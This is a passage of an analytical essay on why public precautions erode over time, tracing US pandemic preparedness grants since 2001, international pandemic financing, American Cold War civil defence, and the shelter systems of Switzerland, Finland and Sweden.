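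- Among the 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share built inside the zone was not significantly different before and after floods.
- Founders may have remembered perfectly well and still built by the river, because they needed water every day and a great flood came once in several generations. Safe sites were also running out by the 17th century.
- They grouped the years into 25-year generations, so they could not have detected a faster fade.

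Most pandemic preparedness must be renewed every year, which makes it more vulnerable to fading concern than a one-off precaution. A household that stops worrying can drop its insurance the next year, but a village built on high ground stays there after its founders die.

### Two American grants since the anthrax letters

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The attacks led to two federal grant programmes. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme (PHEP) funds laboratories, disease tracking and emergency staff at state and local health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) pays for hospitals, ambulance services and health departments to plan together for a surge of patients.

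PHEP began with $940 million in fiscal 2002 (the American fiscal year starts the previous October), and HPP peaked at $515 million in fiscal 2003. In fiscal 2024 the awards were $654 million and $240 million, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

To see what those sums could buy, multiply the old amount by the rise in consumer prices and compare the result with the new one. The American consumer price index averaged 179.9 in 2002, 184.0 in 2003 and 313.7 in 2024. For PHEP, this gives

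$940 million × 313.7 / 179.9 ≈ $1,639 million.

The $654 million awarded in 2024 is 40% of that.

| | PHEP | HPP |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | $940 million (2002) | $515 million (2003) |
| The same in 2024 prices | $1,639 million | $878 million |
| Awards in fiscal 2024 | $654 million | $240 million |
| Fall in cash | 30% | 53% |
| Fall after inflation | 60% | 73% |

These figures somewhat overstate the falls, because the early ones are what Congress provided and the later ones are what the government passed on to states and cities. The difference matters most for HPP. Trust for America's Health, a non-profit group that campaigns for more public health money, explains in *Hospital Preparedness Program* that the same budget line also pays for a network of treatment centres for dangerous infections and for four regional disaster partnerships. Congress appropriated $295.5 million for that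 line in fiscal 2022. Comparing the 2003 and 2022 appropriations, adjusted for inflation by the same method, gives a fall of 64%. The group itself calculated 62% for 2003 to 2021. HPP's real fall was therefore probably closer to two-thirds than three-quarters.

Inflation caused much of this decline without anyone voting for a cut. Even if Congress had given PHEP $940 million every year, the money would have lost 43% of its value by 2024. Cuts to the cash budget took away 30% of what was left. PHEP's decline is therefore more a case of policy drift than of deliberate cuts, much like the frozen budgets of international nuclear inspectors. HPP is different because its cash budget fell by about half.

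Some of the decline in funding might have been sensible. Early grants paid for one-time setup, and keeping a laboratory going can cost less than building it. The years without another attack on the scale of those that prompted the funding are also some evidence that bioterrorism is rarer than people feared in 2001. But HPP's funding fell well below Congress's own benchmark. A 2006 law authorized $474 million a year for the program, and by fiscal 2021 Congress was appropriating only $280 million.

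The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists 15 public health and four health care capabilities that the grants are meant to support, such as testing for a new pathogen on a large scale. GAO found that the department neither collects nor analyses information on whether states have them. States must complete 34 activities over five years to receive PHEP money and 29 for HPP, including drills and written plans, but nobody combines the results to assess what the country could handle. GAO also found that the two agencies in charge had let their coordination lapse. They managed the grants jointly from 2012 to 2018 and now rely on informal monthly meetings, for which they keep no agendas. HHS accepted GAO's recommendations.

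### What each outbreak did to the budgets

The anthrax attacks led to the yearly grants, and no later emergency led to a comparable increase in them. Congress responded to each one with a large sum of emergency money, while the yearly budgets kept falling or stayed flat.

Congress voted more than $7 billion in emergency funds for the 2009 influenza pandemic and, at the end of 2014, more than $5 billion for the West African Ebola epidemic. Yet by 2017, PHEP's cash budget was about 31% below its starting level and HPP's was about half its peak. The Ebola epidemic did lead to a treatment network, now funded within HPP's budget line, which had 10 regional centres and 55 smaller ones in the early 2020s.

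Covid-19 was a far bigger shock, but surprisingly little of it shows up in these two programmes' budgets. PHEP had roughly $650 million in 2017 and awarded $654 million in 2024, while prices rose 28%. Congress raised the HPP line by 5.5% in fiscal 2022, from $280 million to $295.5 million, but consumer prices rose about 8% that year. The hospital programme could therefore buy slightly less in the pandemic's third year than in its second.

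The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency that runs PHEP, has fared better, at least before inflation. The Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's research staff, reports that the agency's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2021. Congress raised it in 2022 and 2023, and it has been fairly steady since, at $9.227 billion in fiscal 2026. After inflation, the budget may not have grown. If the CDC received close to $8 billion in 2021, that was worth about $9.3 billion in 2024 dollars, which is more than the agency received in 2026.

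Emergency money can still help when it comes late, but it depends on the yearly programmes more than one would guess from the budget figures. During Covid-19, the government sent emergency funds to hospitals through the coalitions HPP had already built, which by June 2021 included 92% of the country's acute care hospitals. A state that has let its coalition decline has no quick way to spend emergency money. Relying on emergency funding still appeals to politicians, because voters reward relief and rarely notice the yearly upkeep.

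### The attempt to abolish hospital preparedness grants

In May 2025, President Trump's administration asked Congress to end HPP. According to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund ‘wasteful’*, the administration called the programme "wasteful and unfocused" and argued that states and cities should pay for their own plans. States run by both parties objected. Texas had received more than $20 million that year, and a spokesperson said the state was unlikely to replace it soon because its budget was already fixed until August 2027. California, which received nearly $29 million, had a large deficit.

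HPP was one of 214 health programmes and activities that the administration wanted to eliminate in fiscal 2026, by Trust for America's Health's (2026) count. Congress mostly declined. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* records that the act the president signed on 3 February 2026 gave the departments of labour, health and education 29.9% more discretionary money than the administration had requested. HHS got 0.2% more than in 2025, and the CDC's core programmes got 0.2% less. These totals can't show how HPP fared, because its awards amount to only about 0.2% of the HHS total.

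An appropriation also does less good if the executive branch is slow to spend it. HPP money that states expected in July 2025 mostly arrived in late September. Healthbeat also cited a New York Times report that the agency in charge of HPP had lost 81% of its employees in a year. Project grants issued by the CDC fell by 71.9% in fiscal 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, though these grants cover much besides preparedness. A health department that doesn't know whether its money will come may stop hiring epidemiologists even if no programme has been repealed.

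For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $5.485 billion for the CDC's core programmes, 41% less than in 2026, partly because some programmes would move to other agencies. *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system* (McGill, 2026) reports that the proposals again include large cuts to emergency preparedness, and that public health leaders hoped Congress would reject them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 lists preparedness among the bill's critical investments. It would also require departments to report every month which continuing grants had gone out more than 14 days late. The statement is a committee recommendation and has no force of its own.

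The yearly budget gives every administration a chance to stop paying, but so far it has also let Congress keep paying over the president's objection. The grants' recipients helped, because 62 health departments receive PHEP money, including one in every state, and few members of Congress can vote to end it without hearing objections from their own state.

### The Pandemic Fund and the UN declaration

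Poorer countries depend partly on outside help to detect outbreaks early. In 2022, after Covid-19 emerged, governments set up the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers, to pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group formed during the pandemic, reports in *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) that the Fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, including $700 million from the United States. The Fund awarded $855 million to 47 projects in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it also quickly approved $129 million for ten countries facing mpox.

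The Independent Panel estimates that preparedness needs an extra $10–15 billion a year in international funding. The Fund grants roughly $430 million a year, about 3–4% of that. Its next funding round also looked precarious. By May 2025 it had raised $1 billion in pledges towards a goal of $2 billion, but $667 million of that came from the United States, which was by then pulling out of global health work. The other pledges covered a sixth of the goal.

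Other arrangements were even weaker. The International Monetary Fund agreed in October 2024 to cooperate on using one of its loan facilities for pandemic preparedness, but by April 2025 none of the facility's loans included it. A contingency fund at the World Health Organization (WHO), meant to finance the response to a new outbreak within days, paid out $55.5 million in 2024 and took in $22 million, a shortfall it can't sustain for many years.

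In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank founded in 2018 to monitor this problem, published its assessment of the decade since Ebola and concluded that the world was not safer from pandemics. In its announcement, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board acknowledges that new initiatives have improved some aspects of preparedness, but argues that rising risks are outpacing them. It reports that development assistance has fallen to levels last seen in 2009, though it doesn't specify whether this means aid for health or aid in general. Covid-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach poor countries, and even after that experience, mpox vaccines took almost two years.

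The Board wants a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk. Its own mandate ends in 2026.

Governments had planned to renew their commitment to pandemic preparedness at the United Nations with a declaration calling for more money, better laboratories and wider access to vaccines. Diplomats expected to adopt it by consensus on 25 September but failed to do so. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that attention at the gathering had shifted to wars, natural disasters and artificial intelligence, even as a fast-growing Ebola outbreak spread in Congo. Khalilur Rahman, the General Assembly's president, admitted that "sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened".

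But the objections were about policy and had little to do with forgetting. The United States complained of "divisive ideologies" in the text. It also objected to references to a planned system for countries to share samples of dangerous pathogens in return for vaccines, tests and treatments. The European Union wanted more accountability for the money, and Germany wanted a stronger focus on prevention.

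On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the declaration by vote instead, 153 to 3. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) lists the United States, Israel and Argentina against, with New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. The declaration isn't binding. Countries have had the text of a binding treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, since 2025, but they can't sign it until they settle the details of the sharing system. Those talks have stalled, and WHO members won't formally return to them until May 2027.

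### Whether the sums requested are justified

Funding that falls short of what campaigners asked for is evidence of erosion only if they asked for the right amount. REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, thinks they didn't. *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the case made by an expert panel of the G20, a forum of large economies. The panel estimated that the world needed at least $34 billion a year in extra public money for pandemics and promised a return of 300 to one. By comparison, the world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria, which kills people every year.

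Von Agris and colleagues attack three assumptions behind the figures:

1. **Pandemic risk is rising.** Researchers have recorded more outbreaks since the 1960s, but they have also gained genetic sequencing and rapid tests, so they can now identify outbreaks that doctors would once have missed. One of the panel's sources counted 72 outbreaks from 1963 to 2019, leaving out influenza. Together they killed 17,232 people in 57 years, and 15,771 of those died of Ebola or the related Marburg virus.
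2. **The next pandemic will cost what Covid-19 cost.** The Covid-19 figure includes the economic damage from lockdowns and the cost of stimulus programmes, which governments had not used in earlier pandemics and might not use again.
3. **The spending would work.** The promised return requires preparedness to stop pandemics or shrink them greatly, and the evidence for that is thin.

The first criticism is partly right. Better detection must explain some of the increase, and a count of outbreaks is a poor guide to deaths. But the death toll is low because the count excludes influenza, which caused several of the worst pandemics of the past century or so, and stops in 2019, so it misses Covid-19. The Independent Panel puts Covid-19's toll at some 28 million excess deaths, about 1,600 times as many as all 72 outbreaks combined. When a few enormous events cause nearly all the harm, we can learn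 very little about the average from a long stretch of small ones.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for the other side. The G20 panel relied on a model in which respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. That average would require a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 about every eleven years, or a much worse one less often. Von Agris and colleagues point out that the estimate depends heavily on medieval plague and other disasters from before antibiotics. Antibiotics don't stop viruses, so not all the older pandemics should be excluded. Still, one Covid-19 per century would mean an average of 280,000 deaths a year, roughly a ninth of the model's figure.

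Even if the panel overstated the return a hundredfold, the spending would still pay back three dollars for every one. The third assumption therefore matters most, because the return depends on the programmes working, and even if they do, spending on malaria might save more lives. GAO found that the American government doesn't measure what its own grants achieve, so neither critics nor supporters can show whether the money is wasted.

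The Brownstone Institute, an American think tank known for opposing Covid lockdowns, supported REPPARE's work, and many of the reports that call for more money come from groups that exist to promote it. Neither fact settles the argument. REPPARE's case is strongest against the large global funding requests and much weaker against PHEP and HPP, which together awarded $894 million in 2024, or about $2.60 per American.

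### Panic, neglect and distrust

Public health experts often describe this history as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding surges after a crisis and shrinks in the quiet years. Congress did approve billions of dollars within months when crises hit in 2009, 2014 and 2020, but the claim of neglect needs some qualification.

Unlike flood insurance, the American grants have not returned to their old level. HPP did not exist before the attacks of 2001, and more than twenty years later it was still paying out $240 million a year. Funding rose with the first crisis and has declined slowly since. At the average pace so far, PHEP loses half its real value about every 17 years, and HPP about every 11 to 13. That is slower than the decline in flood insurance, which makes sense because staff, recipients and a line in last year's budget help keep a programme going, while households rely only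 on their own memory.

Legislators paid for the emergency response to influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, but they did not restore the yearly grants they had cut. If they had cut the grants mainly because they forgot about epidemics, these outbreaks should have prompted them to restore the money, so inattention to upkeep describes their behavior better than forgetting does.

General austerity also played a large part. From fiscal 2012 to fiscal 2021, a federal law capped most of the spending that Congress decides on each year. The CDC's core budget stayed flat over almost exactly the same period. It rose in 2022, just after the caps ended, but concern about Covid-19 was also at its height then, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Abroad, Britain, France and Germany have cut their aid budgets or announced that they will, and preparedness is losing money along with nearly everything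 else those budgets paid for.

Since 2020, distrust has become at least as important as forgetting. The United States and Argentina both gave the WHO's handling of Covid-19 as one reason for leaving it, as von Agris and colleagues note. Both governments remembered the pandemic but drew a different lesson from it. The Monitoring Board found that Ebola and Covid-19 both damaged trust in government, and that the polarization outlasted the emergencies. HPP's case is more ordinary, because the administration objected to waste and to federal responsibility. It applied the same reasoning to programmes unrelated to epidemics, and would have cut the Environmental Protection Agency by more than half.

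Nobody has separated these causes statistically, and the record is too short and the causes too intertwined to do it well. The timing roughly suggests that most of the decline before 2020 came from general spending limits and budgets that weren't adjusted for inflation, and that fading concern kept people from fighting harder for the money. It also suggests that the threats since 2025 come mainly from people who oppose the programmes or the institutions behind them. Reminders help against fading concern, but they may do nothing about this opposition, or may make it worse, because some voters remember the lockdowns more bitterly than the disease.

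## Civil defence: whether people believe the precaution works

Civil defence protects civilians from attack with measures such as shelters, sirens and evacuation plans. Many people thought it couldn't work against nuclear weapons, and some thought it would be dangerous if it did. These objections were more basic than those to the pandemic grants, whose critics mostly argued that the money was wasted or that somebody else should pay. The United States never built much of a system and let most of it decay. Switzerland and Finland kept theirs after the Cold War. Sweden ran its system down and is now paying to rebuild it.

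### American civil defence from 1950 to 1994

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Congress responded with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which made states and cities mainly responsible for civil defence. A new federal agency would guide them and pay half the cost of their equipment.

The agency asked for $403 million in its first year and got $31.8 million. For fiscal years 1951 to 1953, President Truman requested $1,538 million and Congress granted $150 million, just under a tenth, according to Yoshpe's *Our Missing Shield* (1981), a history commissioned by FEMA.

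Timing is part of the explanation, because Congress took up the first request in March 1951, when the front in Korea was beginning to stabilize and the fear of a wider war had eased. The agency also argued its case badly, as *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1986) recounts. Its director, Millard Caldwell, gave an offhand estimate that complete protection would cost $300 billion, and he couldn't say how many lives that would save. Members of Congress came to treat $300 billion as the price of a merely adequate system, which made a few million look pointless. When they asked why the agency wanted $250 million for shelters, an official said it seemed a good first start. The agency asked for the same amount in each of the next two years.

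President Eisenhower agreed with Congress that states and cities should carry most of the burden of civil defence. In 1957 a panel of his own advisers, the Gaither Committee, recommended spending $25 billion on shelters against fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. The panel expected this to prevent nearly half the casualties of a nuclear war. Eisenhower refused because he wanted a balanced budget and thought the money would be better spent on other kinds of defence. He also feared that a national shelter system could end in a "garrison state", according to the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower*. His administration instead advised homeowners on building their own shelters.

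President Kennedy described civil defence as insurance. He told Congress in May 1961 that the threat of retaliation might deter a rational enemy but could not rule out "an irrational attack, a miscalculation, or an accidental war". That summer, during a crisis over Berlin, he asked for $207.6 million to find, mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings, and Congress granted the full amount.

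| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Granted, in 1977 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 | 99 |
| 1957 | 123.2 | 93.6 | 243 |
| 1962 | 207.6 | 207.6 | 580 |
| 1963 | 756.9 | 128.0 | 285 |
| 1965 | 358.0 | 105.2 | 219 |
| 1969 | 77.3 | 60.5 | 111 |
| 1980 | 108.6 | 100.0 | 80 |

(The last figure for 1962 also counts $49.6 million that the Pentagon took over from the previous civil defence agency.)

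Funding peaked in fiscal 1962, which ended in June 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis that October, though writers often link the two. Congress had also turned against Kennedy's next request before the crisis. He had asked for $695 million, of which $495 million needed a new law. The committees delayed their hearings on that law, then cut the other $200 million to $113 million.

Kennedy had also lost some of his enthusiasm. His Berlin speech had set off a shelter craze and an ugly public argument over whether a family could shoot neighbours who tried to get into its shelter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014), he said he wished he had never raised the subject.

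The missile crisis revived interest but brought in little money. People asked their local civil defence directors where to go, and Kennedy ordered officials to stock shelters faster. In 1963 the House of Representatives passed a bill to subsidize shelters in hospitals, schools and similar buildings. But Albert Thomas, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the money, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." A Senate subcommittee shelved the bill in March 1964, after President Johnson failed to confirm that he wanted it.

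By the time of Kennedy's death the survey had located 110 million shelter spaces, but officials had stocked only 14 million of them. A long, mostly quiet decline followed. The government stopped stocking shelters once it had used up the supplies it bought in the early 1960s, and didn't replace those that expired. It planned to stock shelters during the next crisis instead. In 1975 the Pentagon began planning "crisis relocation", in which city dwellers would move to the countryside during several days of rising tension. President Reagan requested $252 million for fiscal 1983, the first instalment of a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme based largely on this idea. Congress granted $147.8 million. In 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress repealed the 1950 Act and moved what remained of its powers into general disaster law.

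### Forgetting and reasoned doubt

Changes in weapons gave Americans the best reasons for doubt. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces how they overtook one plan after another:

1. **Atomic bombs on aircraft.** Radar would give a city several hours' warning, so people could drive a short distance out of town. The surrounding countryside would be unharmed and could send help.
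2. **Hydrogen bombs, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1953.** These were so much more powerful that a short drive was no longer enough, and moderately strong shelters inside a city would not survive.
3. **Fallout.** An American test in March 1954 showed that lethal radiation could cover thousands of square miles. Evacuees might drive straight into it, and the countryside would be sheltering too and unable to help.
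4. **Long-range missiles, from 1957.** These cut the warning from hours to about half an hour, too little to evacuate a city.

Officials tried to keep up and sometimes looked foolish. Under one plan from the mid-1950s, people fleeing by highway would dig trenches beside the road and cover them with tarpaper when the bombs were due. Secrecy made matters worse, because the civil defence agency knew by mid-1954 how far fallout could spread but couldn't tell the public why its plans were changing until February 1955.

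Scepticism about evacuation and blast shelters was therefore mostly based on the evidence. When the House Appropriations Committee cut Reagan's request, it explained that it supported more civil defence but didn't believe crisis relocation would work. As late as 1990, the evacuation plan for Fairfax County, near Washington, would have sent 45,400 residents on a five-hour drive to a rural county in West Virginia. Their arrival would have more than doubled that county's population, and nobody had set aside food or shelter for them.

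The same doubts are much weaker against fallout shelters, which don't have to survive a direct hit. In 1971 the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, found that they could still save millions of people, even though nuclear arsenals had grown enormously over the previous decade. Blanchard writes that every government study of civil defence from 1945 to 1974 found that it could make a difference of tens of millions of lives. He worked on civil defence at FEMA, and a study can assume that people reach well-stocked shelters in time. But the studies agree on the main point, and what happened in the House in 1963 also suggests that the case was respectable. Most members of the subcommittee that took up Kennedy's shelter bill began as sceptics or opponents. After months of testimony they voted for it. (Blanchard gives some of the credit to the poor quality of the opposing witnesses.)

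Some people who did not believe in shelters had looked at the evidence less closely. Thomas liked to repeat the mayor of Hamburg's remark to him that the safest place during the city's bombing in the Second World War was outdoors. Whether or not that was true in Hamburg, it was terrible advice for fallout. Thomas also considered stockpiles unnecessary because America had drugstores everywhere. He controlled the subcommittee that wrote the budget, so his opinion counted for more than those of the members who had attended the hearings.

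Another objection was that the United States already had a defence in the threat of retaliation. This was a weak argument against the expense of civil defence. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) calculated that the government had spent $532 million on civil defence in 11 years, less than it spent on the Navaho, a missile that never entered service. Congress went on funding the forces behind deterrence for decades, and abolishing civil defence would hardly have helped to pay for them. Blast shelters would have cost far more, and they did compete with a proposed system for shooting down missiles. But the Pentagon's research chief had testified in 1960 that money spent on fallout shelters would save more lives than the same amount spent on the interceptors.

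The deterrence argument was more serious as a claim about the risk of war. Some critics worried that leaders who believed their people could survive would take more chances, or that the Soviet Union would see a big shelter programme as preparation for a first strike. The Committee called this the "too effective" argument, and answered that strength and preparedness are more likely to prevent a war than to cause one. The disagreement turns on two quantities: how many lives civil defence saves if war comes, and how much it changes the chance of war. If it prevents a share s of the deaths, it saves lives on balance as long as it multiplies the chance of war by less than

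1 / (1 − s).

Bardyl Tirana, who ran the US civil defence programme in the late 1970s, estimated that a large attack would kill about 140 million Americans and that 30 years of civil defence might save six to eight million of them. If it prevented about 5% of the deaths, the programme would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by a little over 5%, say from 10% to 10.6%. The Gaither Committee's plan was supposed to prevent nearly half the casualties, so it would have had to almost double the chance of war to cancel its benefit. The argument that civil defence does harm by making war more likely is therefore strongest against a programme that saves few lives, but such a programme is also the least likely to alarm an enemy or embolden a president. Nobody could measure how civil defence affected the chance of war, or even establish whether it raised or lowered it.

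Better relations with the Soviet Union gave a further reason to cut civil defence spending. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences, on the theory that each was safer if neither could protect itself. Effective shelters would have undermined that. But spending had already fallen by about four-fifths from its peak, so the agreement can explain only why it stayed low. The risk of war rose again at the end of the 1970s, and President Carter adopted a more ambitious civil defence policy, but he then requested hardly any extra money for it.

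Responsibility for the programme moved five times in under 30 years. It went from its own agency to a combined one in 1958, to the Pentagon in 1961, to the Army in 1964, to a separate defence agency in 1972 and to FEMA in 1979. The programme must have lost experience and allies along the way, though the moves look more like a symptom of its decline than a cause. The largest cut came in fiscal 1963, while the programme reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. The Army took over weeks after the Senate had shelved the shelter bill.

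Ordinary forgetting explains the least. The flood insurance buyers in Gallagher's study stayed worried for years, while public concern about civil defence was almost back to its old level within months of the Berlin crisis. The members of Congress who cut the budget in 1962 still remembered 1961, but they were less frightened. The programme had been funded because people were afraid, and few supported it for other reasons. Neglect better describes what came later, when water and food expired in basements without anyone deciding to give up on shelters.

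Underfunding also made the doubts about civil defence more justified. A shelter without water can't keep people alive for two weeks, and an evacuation plan is of little use if the receiving towns have no supplies. *The Effects of Nuclear War* noted that "no one at all" thought the country had an effective civil defence. That view was correct by then, partly because budgets had been small for three decades. Caldwell had warned the Senate about this in 1951, saying that Congress should support civil defence if it was a necessity and that "if it is less than vital, it should be abandoned", but Congress did neither.

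Small benefits can still be worth a small price. Yoshpe's yearly figures add up to about $4.7 billion in 1977 dollars from 1951 to 1980. Suppose that the programme would have saved seven million people in a war, and that the chance of war over those 30 years was only 1%. On average it then saved

0.01 × 7 million = 70,000 lives,

at about $67,000 each, which is cheap by the usual standards of public safety. This is only a rough guide, since Tirana's estimate was for an attack in the late 1970s, and it assumes that civil defence had no effect on the chance of war. Still, it shows that a programme can fail to protect most people and be worth having.

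In polls, the public supported civil defence more than Congress did. Yoshpe reports that a vast majority favoured an adequate programme, and that people overestimated how much the government was doing. Few were willing to pay for protection themselves. By one estimate, Americans had about 200,000 home shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households. Some models cost more than $4,000, about a year's income, but plans for much cheaper ones were easy to get.

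### Three countries that built shelters

Switzerland set out in the 1960s to give every resident a place in a shelter, and it has nearly done so. It has about 370,000 private and public shelters with room in principle for the whole population, although some city centres and outlying areas fall short, according to BABS's *Shelters for the population*. (BABS is the federal civil protection office.)

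Property owners pay for most of this. Where a municipality doesn't have enough places, anyone who builds a large residential building must include a shelter, equip it and maintain it. According to swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters*, the rule normally applies to buildings with at least 38 rooms, and a building of that size needs 25 places. An owner who doesn't build a shelter pays a fee of 1,400 Swiss francs per place, or 35,000 francs for 25 places. Municipalities use the fees to build public shelters and renovate old ones. Inspectors must visit every shelter at least every ten years, and owners must be able to ready theirs within five days.

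The government tightened these rules in January 2026. Extensions and conversions now count as new buildings, and cantons (Swiss states) can require shelters in smaller buildings where there are too few shelter places.

Even so, parts of the Swiss system have deteriorated. Many ventilation units and gas filters are over 40 years old and need replacing. Some older shelters have no beds or toilets, because the law has only required them since 1987. Swissinfo reported that officials had considered closing private shelters with fewer than seven places, because manufacturers no longer make the ventilation units and refitting would cost more than it was worth. BABS now says it has no plans to abolish small shelters altogether, with decisions made case by case.

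Finland has a similar system. The owner of a new building larger than about 1,200 square metres generally has to include a shelter and pay for it. In the early 2020s the country had around 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Many of the shelters serve as car parks, sports halls or swimming pools, and owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours. Most of the people without a place live in detached houses and rural areas. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Finland kept training conscripts and maintained its emergency stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies, which it funds with a small levy on energy. It also still runs the courses, begun in 1961, that teach senior officials and business leaders how the country would function in a war.

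Sweden built on a comparable scale. It still has 64,000 shelters with space for around seven million people (The Local, *Sweden to give its defence shelters a 100 million kronor makeover*, 2025), about two-thirds of the population. After the Cold War, Sweden cut its armed forces sharply and let much of its "total defence", the combined military and civilian system, lapse. It stopped adding shelters in 2002. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 led the government to revive total defence the following year.

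| | Switzerland | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to build new shelters | Yes, in larger residential buildings where places are short | Yes, in larger buildings | None since 2002 |
| Who pays | Owners, through building costs or fees; municipalities for public shelters | Owners | Owners for routine upkeep; the state for inspections and current upgrades |
| Places as a share of population | About 100%, with local gaps | About 86% | About 66% |
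| Time allowed to make ready | 5 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |

Some recorded shelter places may not be usable, and none of these countries has had to use its shelters in a modern war. The table shows how much protection each country has built, but it is little evidence of how well that protection would perform.

### What it costs Sweden to rebuild

Sweden's civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, put spending on shelter inspections and modernization at 140 million kronor in 2025 and about 200 million in 2026 (*Så går arbetet med upprustningen av landets skyddsrum*, 2026). This is small compared with the rest of the rebuilding. The Swedish Ministry of Defence's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025) proposed 3 billion kronor for 2026, rising to 4.6 billion in 2028, for shelters, medical stockpiles, food reserves and local preparedness. Civil defence is due to receive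 more than 37.5 billion kronor by 2030, according to the Government of Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030*.

There seems to be no sound estimate of how this compares with what Sweden would have paid to keep the old system going. A fair comparison would exclude spending on things the old system never included, subtract the upkeep Sweden would be paying today anyway, and set the remaining cost of catching up against the upkeep saved since the 1990s. If upkeep had cost one billion kronor a year (an invented figure) and Sweden had skipped it for 20 years, the lapse saved money unless catching up costs more than 20 billion, ignoring interest. It may well have saved money. Sweden was also less prepared for those 20 years, but came to no harm as a result.

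The figures for shelters suggest which parts of a precaution can be neglected with little harm. Spending 200 million kronor a year on seven million places comes to about 29 kronor each. A new place in Switzerland costs hundreds of times as much, judging by the fee there. Concrete lasts for decades with little attention, and Sweden never demolished its shelters. It lost more of the things that expire, break or depend on people. Many of the national warning sirens were out of order when the government paid for repairs in 2022, according to The Local.

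Time may be a bigger problem than money. Eleven years after Sweden revived total defence, it is still modernizing the first 48 of its 166 largest shelters. Most of these should be finished between 2026 and 2028 and will hold about 75,000 people, roughly 1% of all shelter places. Inspectors checked 41,000 shelters between 2015 and 2025. They planned another 2,000 for 2026, and at that pace they would need more than eleven years to inspect the remaining 23,000. A government that dismantles a precaution, expecting to rebuild it when danger returns, needs that much warning. American planners also relied on having enough warning, though on a shorter timescale, when they put off stocking shelters until the next crisis.

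### Why some countries kept their shelters

Building rules that spread the cost probably explain much of why Switzerland has sustained its shelter programme. At 1,400 francs a place, shelter for its roughly nine million people would cost about 12.6 billion francs today, or 210 million a year over 60 years. Most of that cost has been included in the price of buildings, at a few hundred or thousand francs per flat, so no finance minister could save it by cutting a budget line. In the United States, the government asked Congress for shelter money every year, and Congress could refuse.

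Such a rule still needs enough public support to pass. Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York proposed compulsory home shelters in 1959 and withdrew the plan a year later under heavy criticism. A rule can also be dropped after it passes, as happened in Sweden, which also put most of its shelters into ordinary buildings. When Sweden stopped adding more, existing owners were no worse off, so people had little reason to protest.

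All three countries allow shelters to be used for other purposes in peacetime, so this doesn't distinguish them. Stockholm's Igeldamms car park doubles as a shelter for 1,200 people (Euronews, 2025), yet Sweden neglected such shelters. Everyday use gives owners a reason to keep a basement dry and accessible, but less reason to maintain the gas filter, which nobody needs until there is a war.

When a precaution shares its budget with a more common danger, the budget can survive even as the precaution lapses. In the United States, shared use kept the civil defence organization going but changed what it did. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, points out that civil defence had always had a second purpose in floods, fires and hurricanes. From 1972 the Nixon administration made this official policy. Local directors liked it because they dealt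 with storms every year and had never faced a nuclear war, and Blanchard found that many of them lost interest in preparing for an attack. FEMA grew out of this arrangement and still exists, but the fallout shelters do not.

Conscription seems to help with staffing. Switzerland assigns people to civil defence if they are unfit for the army but fit enough for this work. Swissinfo's *Not enough Swiss volunteer for civilian protection work* reports that a trial in one canton between 2022 and 2025 found too few volunteers. Even with conscripts the service is short of people, and in January 2026 the government raised the upper age limit to 40, having lowered it to 36 in 2021. But the end of conscription can't explain why Sweden stopped adding shelters, because Sweden suspended conscription eight years later, in 2010. Both decisions more likely followed from a belief that Russia was no longer a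 threat.

That belief explains the timing of Sweden's decisions well. Sweden cut its civil defence when the Soviet Union collapsed and began rebuilding it after Russia annexed Crimea, and neither decision required anyone to change their mind about whether shelters work. Geography is consistent with the contrast between Sweden and Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944. But it doesn't explain Switzerland, which is farther from Russia than Sweden is, has friendly neighbours, and kept its shelters through the same quiet decades.

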